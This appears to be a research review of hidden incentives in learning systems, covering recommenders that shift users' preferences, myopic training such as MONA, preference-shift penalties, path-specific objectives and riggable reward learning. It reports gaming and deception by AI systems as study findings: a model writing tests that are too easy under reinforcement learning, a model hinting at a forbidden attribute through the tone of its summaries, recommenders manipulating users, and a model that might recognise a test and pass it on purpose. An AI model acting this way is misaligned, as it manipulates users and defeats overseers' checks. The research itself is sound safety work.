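Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. The version used here keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. Krueger and colleagues again set the discount factor to zero and had the agent choose at random 10% of the time. In three of the first five runs they show, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

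The agent's average rewards for cooperating and defecting are based on different mixes of previous moves. If each action followed both previous moves equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would defect. But an agent that seldom changes its behavior mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and mostly defects after defecting, for −1/2. Occasionally a random defection follows a cooperation and earns 1/2. Enough of these push the average for defecting above the average for cooperating, and the agent switches to defecting. Each repeated defection then earns −1/2, so the average for defecting falls again and the agent returns to cooperating.

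In the failed runs, both averages hovered around −0.07, which is enough to work out how often the agent cooperated. Cooperating earns −1 after a defection and 0 otherwise, so 7% of cooperations must have followed a defection. By the same reasoning, 43% of defections followed a cooperation. Over a long run the agent switches equally often in each direction, so if p is the share of rounds in which it cooperates,

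0.07 × p = 0.43 × (1 − p),

which gives p = 0.86, in the middle of the observed range.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes a 2021 theorem by Bell and co-authors that helps explain why the agent hovers. When rewards depend on the agent's own policy, algorithms that learn the value of each action can't settle on a policy that looks worse than another while they are following it. They can't settle on steady cooperation, because an agent that cooperates 95% of the time would find that defecting averages 0.45 and cooperating averages −0.05. Steady defection looks best to an agent that is already defecting, so the agent can settle on it.

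The failure depended on how the agents started. In a larger set of runs, the researchers gave each agent a made-up memory of a bad defection and a previous move of cooperation, and 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated. Without that kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. But agents that learned to cooperate were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. Context swapping prevented cooperation in every run.

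Economists study a related effect because pricing algorithms might keep prices high without any agreement between companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), two Q-learners each decide whether to put $2 into a pool, which grows by a factor between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. Each learner always does better by keeping the money, but they mostly invest when the growth factor is high. Since they have no memory of past rounds, they can't be punishing each other for defecting. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) disputes how long such cooperation lasts, and finds that cutting the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 makes it much rarer when the growth factor is 1.6 or less. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies learners that never stop exploring and measures which behavior dominates on average over time, which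 is sensible for agents that never settle.

### The news site

The simulated news site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives and a small neural network predicts which article that reader will click on. The site puts an article in the top position based on the prediction, and the reader clicks on something according to their interests. The reader's type then changes in two ways:

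- Its loyalty, which determines how likely that type is to visit next, rises by 0.03 times its interest in the top article. If the interest is negative, loyalty falls.
- Its interest in the top article rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales its interests so that they don't grow without limit.

The loyalty rule narrows the audience even if no algorithm is designed to do so. Suppose the site always shows one type of reader articles in which its interest is 0.9. After 100 visits, its loyalty has risen by 2.7, and its odds of visiting relative to a type whose loyalty hasn't changed have risen about 15-fold. For a type whose interest in its top articles is only 0.3, those odds rise about 2.5-fold after the same number of visits. Readers who get good recommendations return more often and gain still more loyalty.

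Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial readers. In half of the runs, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. They left out the method's random changes to settings, so any difference had to come from the copying. They ran 20 trials and matched the random seeds of the runs with and without copying.

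Copying made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Better recommendations bring readers back, so anything that speeds up learning should also speed up the shift, even if copying doesn't reward recommenders for changing their audience. The researchers therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, there was less shift with copying than with ordinary training, and above 60% there was more. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive to change their audience.

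A recommender's accuracy is partly a result of the shift in its audience, because readers are easier to predict when only one type is left. Comparing recommenders at equal accuracy is reasonable, but two with the same accuracy may have reached it through different amounts of learning and steering. Testing each finished recommender on the original readers would help separate learning from steering, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula does.

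The researchers built the shift into the site and chose its speed, so the simulation is not evidence that real news sites change their readers. It does support a claim about algorithms, because a different training procedure changed the audience more under the same rules and the same measure of accuracy. The results held up only when the initial mix of readers was fairly even and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. The published formulas also seem incomplete. They scale each reader type's interests to a length of 1, so with ten kinds of article, no forecast of the next click could be right more than about 24% of the time. The reported accuracies above 60% must come from some scaling or scoring that the formulas leave out.

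Context swapping didn't work on the news site. With population-based training, it did not significantly change the speed or size of the shift, and without it, swapping mainly hampered learning. Swapping relies on the copies of an environment staying similar. Here they started out the same but drifted apart as each recommender shaped its own audience, so what a recommender learned from one set of readers could be wrong for the next. A company would face the same problem if it rotated recommenders among groups of real users with different histories.

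### Outer loops in real systems

Few companies run population-based training on their readers, but many compare versions of a recommender and keep the one that does better, so engineers and their experiments can serve as the outer loop. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) suggests that repeated retraining and tuning could push even recommenders trained on short-term measures toward manipulation that improves results in the long run.

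YouTube has automated much of this loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software agents, based on Google's Gemini models, that rewrite parts of YouTube's recommender. The agents first screen their changes on past data and then test the best ones on live traffic, where effects on the measures that matter can take days or weeks to appear. People supply the initial research idea and review the results. One new reward function raised a YouTube-wide measure by 0.05% and a measure for one part of the site by 0.17%. The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten under the manual process.

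In the unit tests, more frequent comparisons among more candidates made failure more likely. But YouTube's agents choose designs and settings, which engineers' systems then train. Population-based training has more direct control over what the recommender does, because it copies the trained recommender. Wang and colleagues also don't report whether the changes they kept altered users' interests or the mix of users, so their results can't show whether the incentive was pursued. The recommender they describe already estimates the long-term value of each ranking, so it isn't myopic anyway. De Pasquale and colleagues call such systems largely experimental, but this one is in production. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that long-horizon training gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift preferences.

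Live experiments can also mislead when a change drives people away. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models users who leave at different rates. During an experiment, either average recommendation quality or the share of users leaving can improve while the other gets worse, even though better recommendations and more users go together in the long run. An outer loop that measured only average quality could keep a change that raised the average by driving away the people it served badly.

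Researchers have recently applied population-based training to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, trained eight models in parallel and replaced those that fell well behind with copies of stronger ones. Populations trained this way did better than eight models trained independently with the same computing budget. The models were ranked on a fixed set of puzzles and tasks that their answers couldn't change, so the incentive Krueger describes was absent. It would be present if a company used this method but ranked chatbots by live users' ratings.

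Some researchers deliberately create this incentive by aiming for performative optimality, which rewards a predictor for steering people. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) offers a way to do this without first modeling how people respond to predictions. A news recommender trained this way could gain by replacing its readers, which Krueger and colleagues would count as cheating. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) notes that the effects on the data compound with each successive model.

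### How far myopia protects users

A myopic learner can change its audience by accident even if its designer keeps every outer loop away from it. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies several platforms competing for the same users. With probability τ, a user goes to the platform they favor out of habit or loyalty. Otherwise, they go to the one whose predictions are most accurate for them. Each platform trains by ordinary gradient descent on data from the users who choose it.

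Suppose half of all users rate a film 5 and half rate it 1, and the first group favors platform A. If A can make only one forecast for everyone, it will learn to forecast 5 and make no errors on its own users, but its average squared error over all users will be 8. Forecasting 3 would reduce that error to 4. Users who compare platforms have no reason to correct this, because those who would rate the film 1 go elsewhere. Narang and colleagues prove that when τ is at least one half, a platform can become arbitrarily bad at predicting the whole population, even when a model exists that would predict everyone well. They call this the overspecialization trap.

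No platform in their model gains by driving users away, and none looks ahead, so hiding the incentive would change nothing. They propose that each platform query its competitors' models and train on the answers, which gives it information about people it never sees. This works if those models are good enough, for instance when one belongs to a known market leader. In tests on film ratings, census records and product reviews, it narrowed the gap for platforms that had been stuck with poor accuracy.

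Google DeepMind researchers have tested myopia as a deliberate safeguard. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only on the reward for its current step, but included in that reward an overseer's judgment of how useful the step would be later. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. With the myopic method, it wrote better tests, and its code did better on tests it hadn't written.

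The protection disappeared when the overseer's judgment depended on results. In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its summary. The researchers designed the task so that knowing the nationality made the decision more accurate. When they scored each summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks good in advance. A recommender company would find this hard to follow because it compares systems by clicks and return visits, which are results.

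Myopic training also does not discourage actions that are rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they already believe because they rate such answers highly. Similarly, a myopic recommender will learn to show a headline that makes readers angrier if it gets an immediate click, since this requires no planning. Farquhar and colleagues add that a myopically trained model may still act on long-term plans it learned some other way, because the method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create.

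*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, which shares an author with the hidden-incentives paper, proposes checking language models for such plans with the prisoner's dilemma test and explains why the results would be hard to interpret. The test evaluates learning algorithms, but a finished model has to be told its goal somehow. If the goal comes in a prompt, the answer may depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating the far-sighted people in its training data. Training the model further on the test itself with myopic rewards would give clearer evidence, and the proposal would treat continued cooperation as a serious warning sign. But a capable model might recognize the test, since the original paper is probably in its training data, and defect to pass.

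## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts before deployment

A company that wants its recommender to plan ahead can't rely on myopic training, so it needs to find out before deployment whether the system will learn to change its users. In 2022, Carroll, Russell and colleagues proposed predicting how a new recommender would shift people's preferences, comparing those shifts with shifts they trust, and penalizing the difference during training.

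### User tampering

A year earlier, Kasirzadeh and Evans had argued in a paper that far-sighted recommenders have a standing incentive to change people. In the published version, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), they use "user tampering" to mean manipulating people's opinions to get more engagement from them later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on a story about federal politics. A causal diagram containing only recommendations, click records and rewards can't explain this difference, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a hidden variable for interests that the records don't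 capture.

The hidden variable gives recommendations a second route to reward. On the intended route, the user clicks a recommendation and the system receives reward. On the second, the recommendation changes the user's interests, which leads to more clicks later. Researchers say that a system has an instrumental control incentive over anything on a route from its actions to its reward. Removing past clicks from the records would block the second route, but then the recommender couldn't learn from its successes.

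Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering learnable if a recommender could gain reward by affecting people's interests. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests.

Their simulation offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The other four users are a moderate left-winger, a centrist and two right-wingers who mirror those on the left. Each article from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. That chance is capped at 75%. The rule greatly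 simplifies a finding that people who saw many opposing views on social media could become more polarized.

A recommender that shows the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing articles would be enough to reach the 75% limit. Those seven would get only 0.7 clicks on average, but the other 23 articles, all left-wing, would get 17.25, for a total of almost 18.

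Q-learning found this strategy. In 10,000 test runs for each user, it spent roughly the first quarter of a run identifying which side a partisan user was on. It showed mostly opposing articles in the second quarter and mostly articles from the user's own side after that. It showed centrists, whom the rule doesn't affect, what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in training.

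The left-wing user also became easier to predict. At first, the best forecast for a left-wing article was that the user wouldn't click, which was right 60% of the time. At the limit, the best forecast was a click, which was right 75% of the time. Right-wing articles were even more predictable, since the user ignored them 90% of the time, but the system got no reward for predicting that correctly.

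Kasirzadeh and Evans built most of the premises of Russell's argument about clicks into their simulation and tested the last one, that a learning algorithm will find the profitable change. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges toward the best policy, whereas the deep version that companies use might have settled on a safe policy even if tampering earned more reward. So the result shows that tampering was the best policy in this small world, but not whether an industrial system would discover it.

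They also tried a crude policy that recommends the first ten articles at random and then sticks to whichever source got the most clicks. They find it troubling that the algorithm converged on tampering even though this safer policy got about as many clicks. But about three of every ten random articles come from the opposing side, so the crude policy polarizes users too, and some of its clicks probably result from that.

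### Predicting preferences under a new recommender

Carroll and colleagues describe a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, that nobody can observe. Each item is a list x of the same length. The engagement a person gets from an item is u_t · x, calculated in the same way as a matrix-factorization score. The person then chooses from a slate, the set of items on the screen, according to

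P(x) ∝ s(x) × exp(β u_t · x),

where s(x) is the share of the slate that consists of items like x. This is the logit rule extended to many options. The method assumes that the designers already know this rule, including the strictness β. It has to learn how preferences change from records of past slates and choices.

Carroll and colleagues train a transformer, the kind of neural network that chatbots use, to estimate from a person's history how likely each possible set of current preferences is. The assumed choice rule turns this estimate into a forecast of what the person will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until its forecasts match the recorded picks. The training data contains no preferences, so the network learns to infer whichever ones would explain the choices under that rule.

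The trained network can then simulate people using a recommender that doesn't exist yet:

1. The new recommender produces a slate.
2. The network estimates the person's current preferences, and the choice rule gives the probability of each pick.
3. The simulation draws a pick at random using those probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to the person's history and returns to the first step.

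Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how preferences would shift across a population. The old recommender may have already changed existing users' preferences, so a second network estimates their initial preferences from their later choices, and a third simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different system.

### The test world

Nobody can check an estimated preference against a real person's true one, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people whose preferences they knew. In the simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 if an item points the same way as the person's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them and −1 if it points the opposite way. Every type of item is equally common, and people start with preferences near 130°.

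People in this world drift toward preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy, an idea adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. They predict future items from the ones they see, so someone whose slate is mostly one type of item expects more of the same and begins to prefer it.

Steering people can raise engagement because β depends on where their preferences are. It peaks at 1 around 80° and at 4 around 270°. An increase in β from 1 to 4 also made cycles very rare in the earlier film example. If a slate shows every type of item equally, the choice rule implies average engagement of 0.45 per step for someone at 80° and 0.86 for someone at 270°. Engagement is higher at 270° only because people there seldom pick something that doesn't suit them. There is no more content there than anywhere else, and people there don't enjoy a perfect match more than others do.

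A far-sighted recommender can therefore gain by shifting people's preferences 140° around the circle, to where their choices are least random. In the terms used for film ratings, this changes both what people prefer and how reliably they express it.

The researchers trained the network on simulated histories of ten steps each, setting aside a quarter of the 10,000 for checking. On those, the network estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. It also forecast fairly well how a population would develop under a random recommender, which had not produced any of the data. But this was an easy test of forecasting for new systems. The random recommender always showed the full range of content, and in half of the histories the recommender had done the same 80% of the time. Company records come mostly from systems that try to raise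 engagement, so they would contain far fewer examples of that.

### Two baselines and a penalty

Carroll and colleagues list some preference shifts they consider reasonably safe and flag any that depart far from them, without trying to define which changes are good or bad. One baseline is the person's initial preferences. They call it very crude because people's tastes normally change. The other is natural preference shifts, ideally the changes a person would go through with full access to all content and full control over the process. Since nobody has that access and control, the researchers instead use the preferences a person would develop under a random recommender. In the test world, a random feed moves most people toward 80°, the nearer of the two peaks.

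To measure how far a recommender has taken someone from a baseline, they add up

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item the person picked, u_t is the person's actual preferences and u_t^safe is the baseline preferences at the same moment. Suppose a recommender has moved someone to 270°, and the person picks an item at 270°. Engagement is 1. Someone still at 130° would have got −0.77 from that item, and someone who had drifted to 80° would have got −0.98. This one pick therefore adds 1.77 to the distance from the initial preferences and 1.98 to the distance from the natural ones.

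The penalized recommender maximizes

engagement − ν₁ × D(initial) − ν₂ × D(random),

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights of the two penalties. If both are one third, the formula simplifies to

⅓ × (x_t · u_t + x_t · u_0 + x_t · u_t^random),

added up over time. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, so their recommender counts how much each pick would please the person as they are, as they were at the start, and as they would have become under a random feed. They present this as a way to hedge, without deciding whose preferences ought to count.

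### What the penalty changed

The researchers first trained and scored recommenders directly on the simulated people, using the true preferences. They compared myopic training with long-horizon training, which also counts later engagement:

| Total engagement, judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
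| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement and concentrated people's preferences in one region. On balance, the items they then chose would have given them no pleasure before their preferences changed. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly, even though its training did not reward the shift. With the penalty, people who used the long-horizon recommender stayed much closer to both baselines.

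The penalty reduced engagement by 30% for long-horizon training, to below what plain myopic training achieved, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Since the appeal of long-horizon training is the extra engagement, a company would have little commercial reason to accept that loss.

In practice, designers would have to train and score a recommender using the learned model of people. The researchers tried this as well:

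| Recommender (long-horizon) | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the simulated people | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on the simulated people | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well when training used the learned model, and the estimates clearly separated the penalized recommenders from the others. But they greatly overrated the recommenders that shifted people's preferences most. For the worst one, the estimated sum was more than twice the true one. The model predicted that people would have liked its choices fairly well if they had developed under a random feed (1.48), but they would actually have disliked them (−1.83). An engineer who used such estimates to rank candidates would have made the right choice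 here, but one who approved anything above a fixed score might have approved a harmful system.

### Doubts about the score

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test world so that a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not every real setting will work this way. They also say that nobody has yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

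The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the equally weighted sum, so 16.05 against 6.33 mostly confirms that the training worked. As a separate check, the researchers plotted where people's preferences went, but they judged the plots by eye. They call the concentration under the unpenalized recommender "potentially concerning" and ask what it would mean if the circle stood for political views. A stricter test would penalize distance from one baseline and then score the result against another baseline not used in training.

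The measured distance can also be negative. With the penalty, people's picks earned 5.28 by their current preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones, a distance of −0.93 from the start. Their preferences had still moved somewhat, and the recommender kept offering items that fit their initial preferences better than their current ones. The formula rewards this because a negative distance adds to the score.

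The measure could also miss changes in the strength of a preference. Facebook (2021) described simulations, on synthetic and real data sets, in which a recommender became increasingly likely to suggest items similar to those a person had initially liked. Someone with a mild interest in one subject might end up obsessed with it. In Carroll's test world, preferences have a direction but no strength, so the measured distance between this person's initial and final preferences would be zero.

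The most basic difficulty is that the assumed choice rule yields coherent preferences whatever the people are like. Suppose someone reliably picks comedy over drama, drama over horror, and horror over comedy. A single list of numbers can't produce that pattern, because u · x gives each genre a score, and the scores put the genres in order. The network must either treat one of the picks as chance or estimate that the person's preferences changed between picks. It could therefore report a stable habit as a preference shift.

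Carroll and colleagues reply that estimating preferences seems too difficult without some such assumption, and that earlier work assumed far more by taking the whole process of preference change as known. With a moderately wrong β, their estimates stayed close to the exact calculation, although larger errors made them worse. Wrong choice rules also predicted people's choices less well, so designers could treat poor predictions as a warning. This check is useful, but it can't distinguish between two accounts that predict the same choices. The researchers accept that several sets of preferences may explain the same choices equally well. They could have avoided this problem by predicting behavior alone, but then they would have had no estimates of the preferences they wanted to protect.

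### Whether a random feed is neutral

Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender to approximate having no recommender because it isn't optimized to influence users, but it can still change their preferences. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a fully random feed would show a partisan user about ten opposing articles out of 30. If each opposing article multiplied the user's loyalty to their own side by 1.1, ten would be enough to push the strongly left-wing user to the 75% limit. The random feed would then polarize this user as much as the tampering recommender did, and a penalty that used the random feed as its baseline would treat that level of polarization as natural.

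The effect also depends on what is in the catalog. Carroll's test world has equal amounts of everything, but a random selection from a video site would mostly reflect what people upload. Because people upload what the site's recommender has rewarded in the past, a random feed would carry over some of that recommender's influence.

A random mixture may not be the best baseline, even for helping people discover their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn what they like from what they have consumed. They learn most accurately in the model when they try one product at a time, because each experience then gives clear information about that product. Other patterns of exposure can sustain a mistaken belief or prevent learning altogether. Two people with the same underlying tastes could then report different preferences after seeing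 different feeds, even if neither feed was designed to influence them.

Carroll and colleagues describe their list of safe shifts as incomplete and don't claim to have found the right baseline. They call their attitude risk-averse, reasoning that if nobody can say which changes are good, staying close to a few that seem acceptable should prevent the worst. This caution means the method will also penalize some harmless recommenders and some beneficial changes. Designers could add other baselines or replace the distance formula.

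Those could include changes that consist only of the system learning what someone already wanted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a randomized experiment on a short-video platform meant to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

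Their explanation is that the recommender had been underestimating some people's interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it never received the clicks that would have corrected the mistake. The campaign forced it to show some, people responded, and it went on recommending similar videos. If this is right, the recommender's estimate of these people's interests changed much more than their interests did.

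Carroll's method could easily misread such a case. Someone who never sees celebrity videos leaves little evidence of liking them, so the method might underestimate their initial interest, and a penalty would then discourage the recommender from acting on what it had learned. Luo and colleagues used exposure logs and differences between users to separate the system's learning from persuasion of the viewers, and they call their evidence consistent with discovery. Some viewers may also have acquired a taste for celebrity videos. Even if the recommender did learn something true about them, people who meant to go to sleep probably wouldn't consider the result an improvement.

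### Removing the incentive instead

A penalty rewards the recommender for keeping people near a baseline, so it still has an incentive to influence what they want. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove that incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say how it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, as with people's political beliefs. They then train the agent to ignore any reward it would get by changing the delicate part.

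In the simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The alternative agent evaluates each plan as if the person would stay put whatever it did. On that assumption, pushing would leave the short path blocked, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short path, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

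Formally, the agent judges an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is the course that the delicate part Z would have taken after some default action ā. For a recommender, Z is people's preferences. Designers can estimate its default course in three ways:

- simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted policy, such as a random one;
- apply a rule for how preferences usually change;
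- freeze preferences as they are now.

Freezing the system's model of the user is the easiest option, but Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on an outdated model.

One of Carroll's three terms also scores items by the preferences a person would have had under a random feed, but the person choosing the items still has the preferences that the actual feed produced. The recommender can therefore raise its score by shifting those preferences toward the random-feed baseline, so that the person picks items they would have liked under that feed. A path-specific recommender gains nothing by changing people's preferences or by keeping them fixed, which is closer to what Krueger and colleagues wanted.

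Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Krueger's simulated news site with population-based training. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. When the outer loop compared recommenders, it scored each one as if readers' interests had followed their default course. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than with ordinary scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The three ways of setting the default course did similarly well, though the simulated random policy did slightly better. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but increased it in the end.

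None of the versions stopped the drift. Readers on this site become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeatedly showing the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not meant to change it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which someone can open easily by pressing the right spots but not by fumbling with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face pressure from many directions. They add that designers can show instability with a single example but have no general way to prove stability.

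A recommender can change people's preferences in harmful ways even when it has no incentive to change them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a recommender that assumes people's tastes never change, when in fact they drift toward what it recommends. Under some conditions, it still learns their preferences correctly. But it can also polarize people, particularly if it mostly repeats what has worked and seldom tries anything else. A penalty like Carroll's could at least detect that change because it measures where people's preferences end up, whereas a path-specific objective does not address it.

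The path-specific approach also needs much of the same information, because designers have to estimate what people want and simulate what they would have wanted otherwise. Beyond a single step, designers can't get the answer from experiments alone, because it combines the results of one recommendation with the preferences that would have followed another. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

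### Attempts on real data

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) used Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, rather than simulated people, to look for signs that changing one's preferences had become harder. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, comes from earlier work by Rakova and Chowdhury. For each reader and type of book, it tracks ratings weighted by how well the books fit the type, and sets a normal range of two standard deviations either side of the recent average. When a reader's weighted ratings go from above that range to below it, the barrier is the sum of the values in between. A larger sum is supposed to mean that the reader had to do more to show a change of taste.

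The barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades, after adjusting for how many ratings each reader gave. Rystrøm says this isn't a "smoking gun", and there are good reasons for caution. Amazon's recommender probably learns more from browsing and purchases than from ratings, there are few observations from the early years, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the recommender. The measure can also be calculated only for readers whose ratings crossed from one side of the range to the other, about 50,000 out of roughly 15 million, so it would leave out anyone whose taste a recommender had completely fixed.

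*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) also estimates preference shifts in real records, such as one reader's sudden loss of interest in children's books, but uses them to improve recommendations. Lankireddy and colleagues note that this line of work deals mainly with shifts that have outside causes. The paper's method has no penalty for shifts that the recommender itself causes.

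*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) also simulates people before deployment, with engagement as the goal. It trains recommenders using a learned model of users and compares them over ten rounds of simulated engagement, the same length as Carroll's histories. The model changes its forecasts when the researchers alter a user's history, so it can represent some effects of past recommendations on later choices. The researchers attribute 48% of its errors to choices that are inherently random or depend on circumstances the data don't record. Such errors may be acceptable when comparing total engagement across many users, but they would make it hard to tell whether a recommender had slightly changed what one user wanted.

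## An agent that chooses whom to ask what it should want

A recommender that shifts preferences has to change people, but an agent that is still learning its goal may be able to raise its score just by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximize it. This arrangement is attractive because people can correct a badly chosen goal when the agent finds an unintended way to score well. But their feedback then helps determine the agent's reward, so the agent can gain by influencing the feedback.

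In the running example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. The child scores 10 with the goal of becoming a banker and 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor, because it is easier to succeed as a banker. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, without either parent lying or changing their mind.

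### One rule and three sets of beliefs

Let h be the complete record of what an agent has done and observed. A learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R is the right reward function given that record. If the child's record is "asked mother, heard banker", the banker goal has a probability of 1. Let μ be one way the world might be, ξ the agent's initial beliefs about which world it is in, and π its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions.

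The learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions in each world so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The world determines which goal is right, or how likely each goal is to be right, and the agent's record matters only as evidence about the world.

The process is unriggable if, after any partial record h_m,

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h) is the same for every policy π,

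where e(h) is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after the record h. In words, nothing the agent does can change the conclusion it should expect to reach. It may become more certain by asking, but it can't know in advance which way the answer will push it. If the condition fails, the process is riggable.

The child's chance of hearing "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) from the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) from the father, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second the father's. The process is therefore unriggable when BD and DB are equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues apply the same learning rule under three sets of beliefs:

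| What the child believes | "Banker" from the mother | "Banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, each 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB or DD, each 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the first set, the parents agree, so the child can learn their shared answer by asking either one. Under the third, the child determines its career by picking which parent to ask.

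The middle case takes a short proof. Suppose the state of the world determined the right goal. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in BB or BD and becomes certain of the banker goal, so that goal must be right in BD. A child who hears "doctor" from the father could be in BD or DD and becomes certain of the doctor goal, so that goal must also be right in BD. The two goals can't both be right in BD, so the child's conclusion depends partly on whom the child asks.

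### Why unriggable is almost uninfluenceable

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent's expected future beliefs about the world must equal its present ones, whatever it plans to do. If the goal depends only on the world, the same is true of the agent's beliefs about the goal.

The converse is only partly true. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every record, so an agent would behave identically under both. The second process may need a larger set of possible worlds. In the four-world career example the original worlds are enough, but the right reward function in BB becomes 3/2 of the banker goal minus 1/2 of the doctor goal, and in BD it becomes half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother averages the two and gets exactly the banker goal. However, the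 BB goal counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent proposed. The theorem helps designers predict behavior, but it doesn't show that the agent is learning anything a parent would recognize as a fact about careers.

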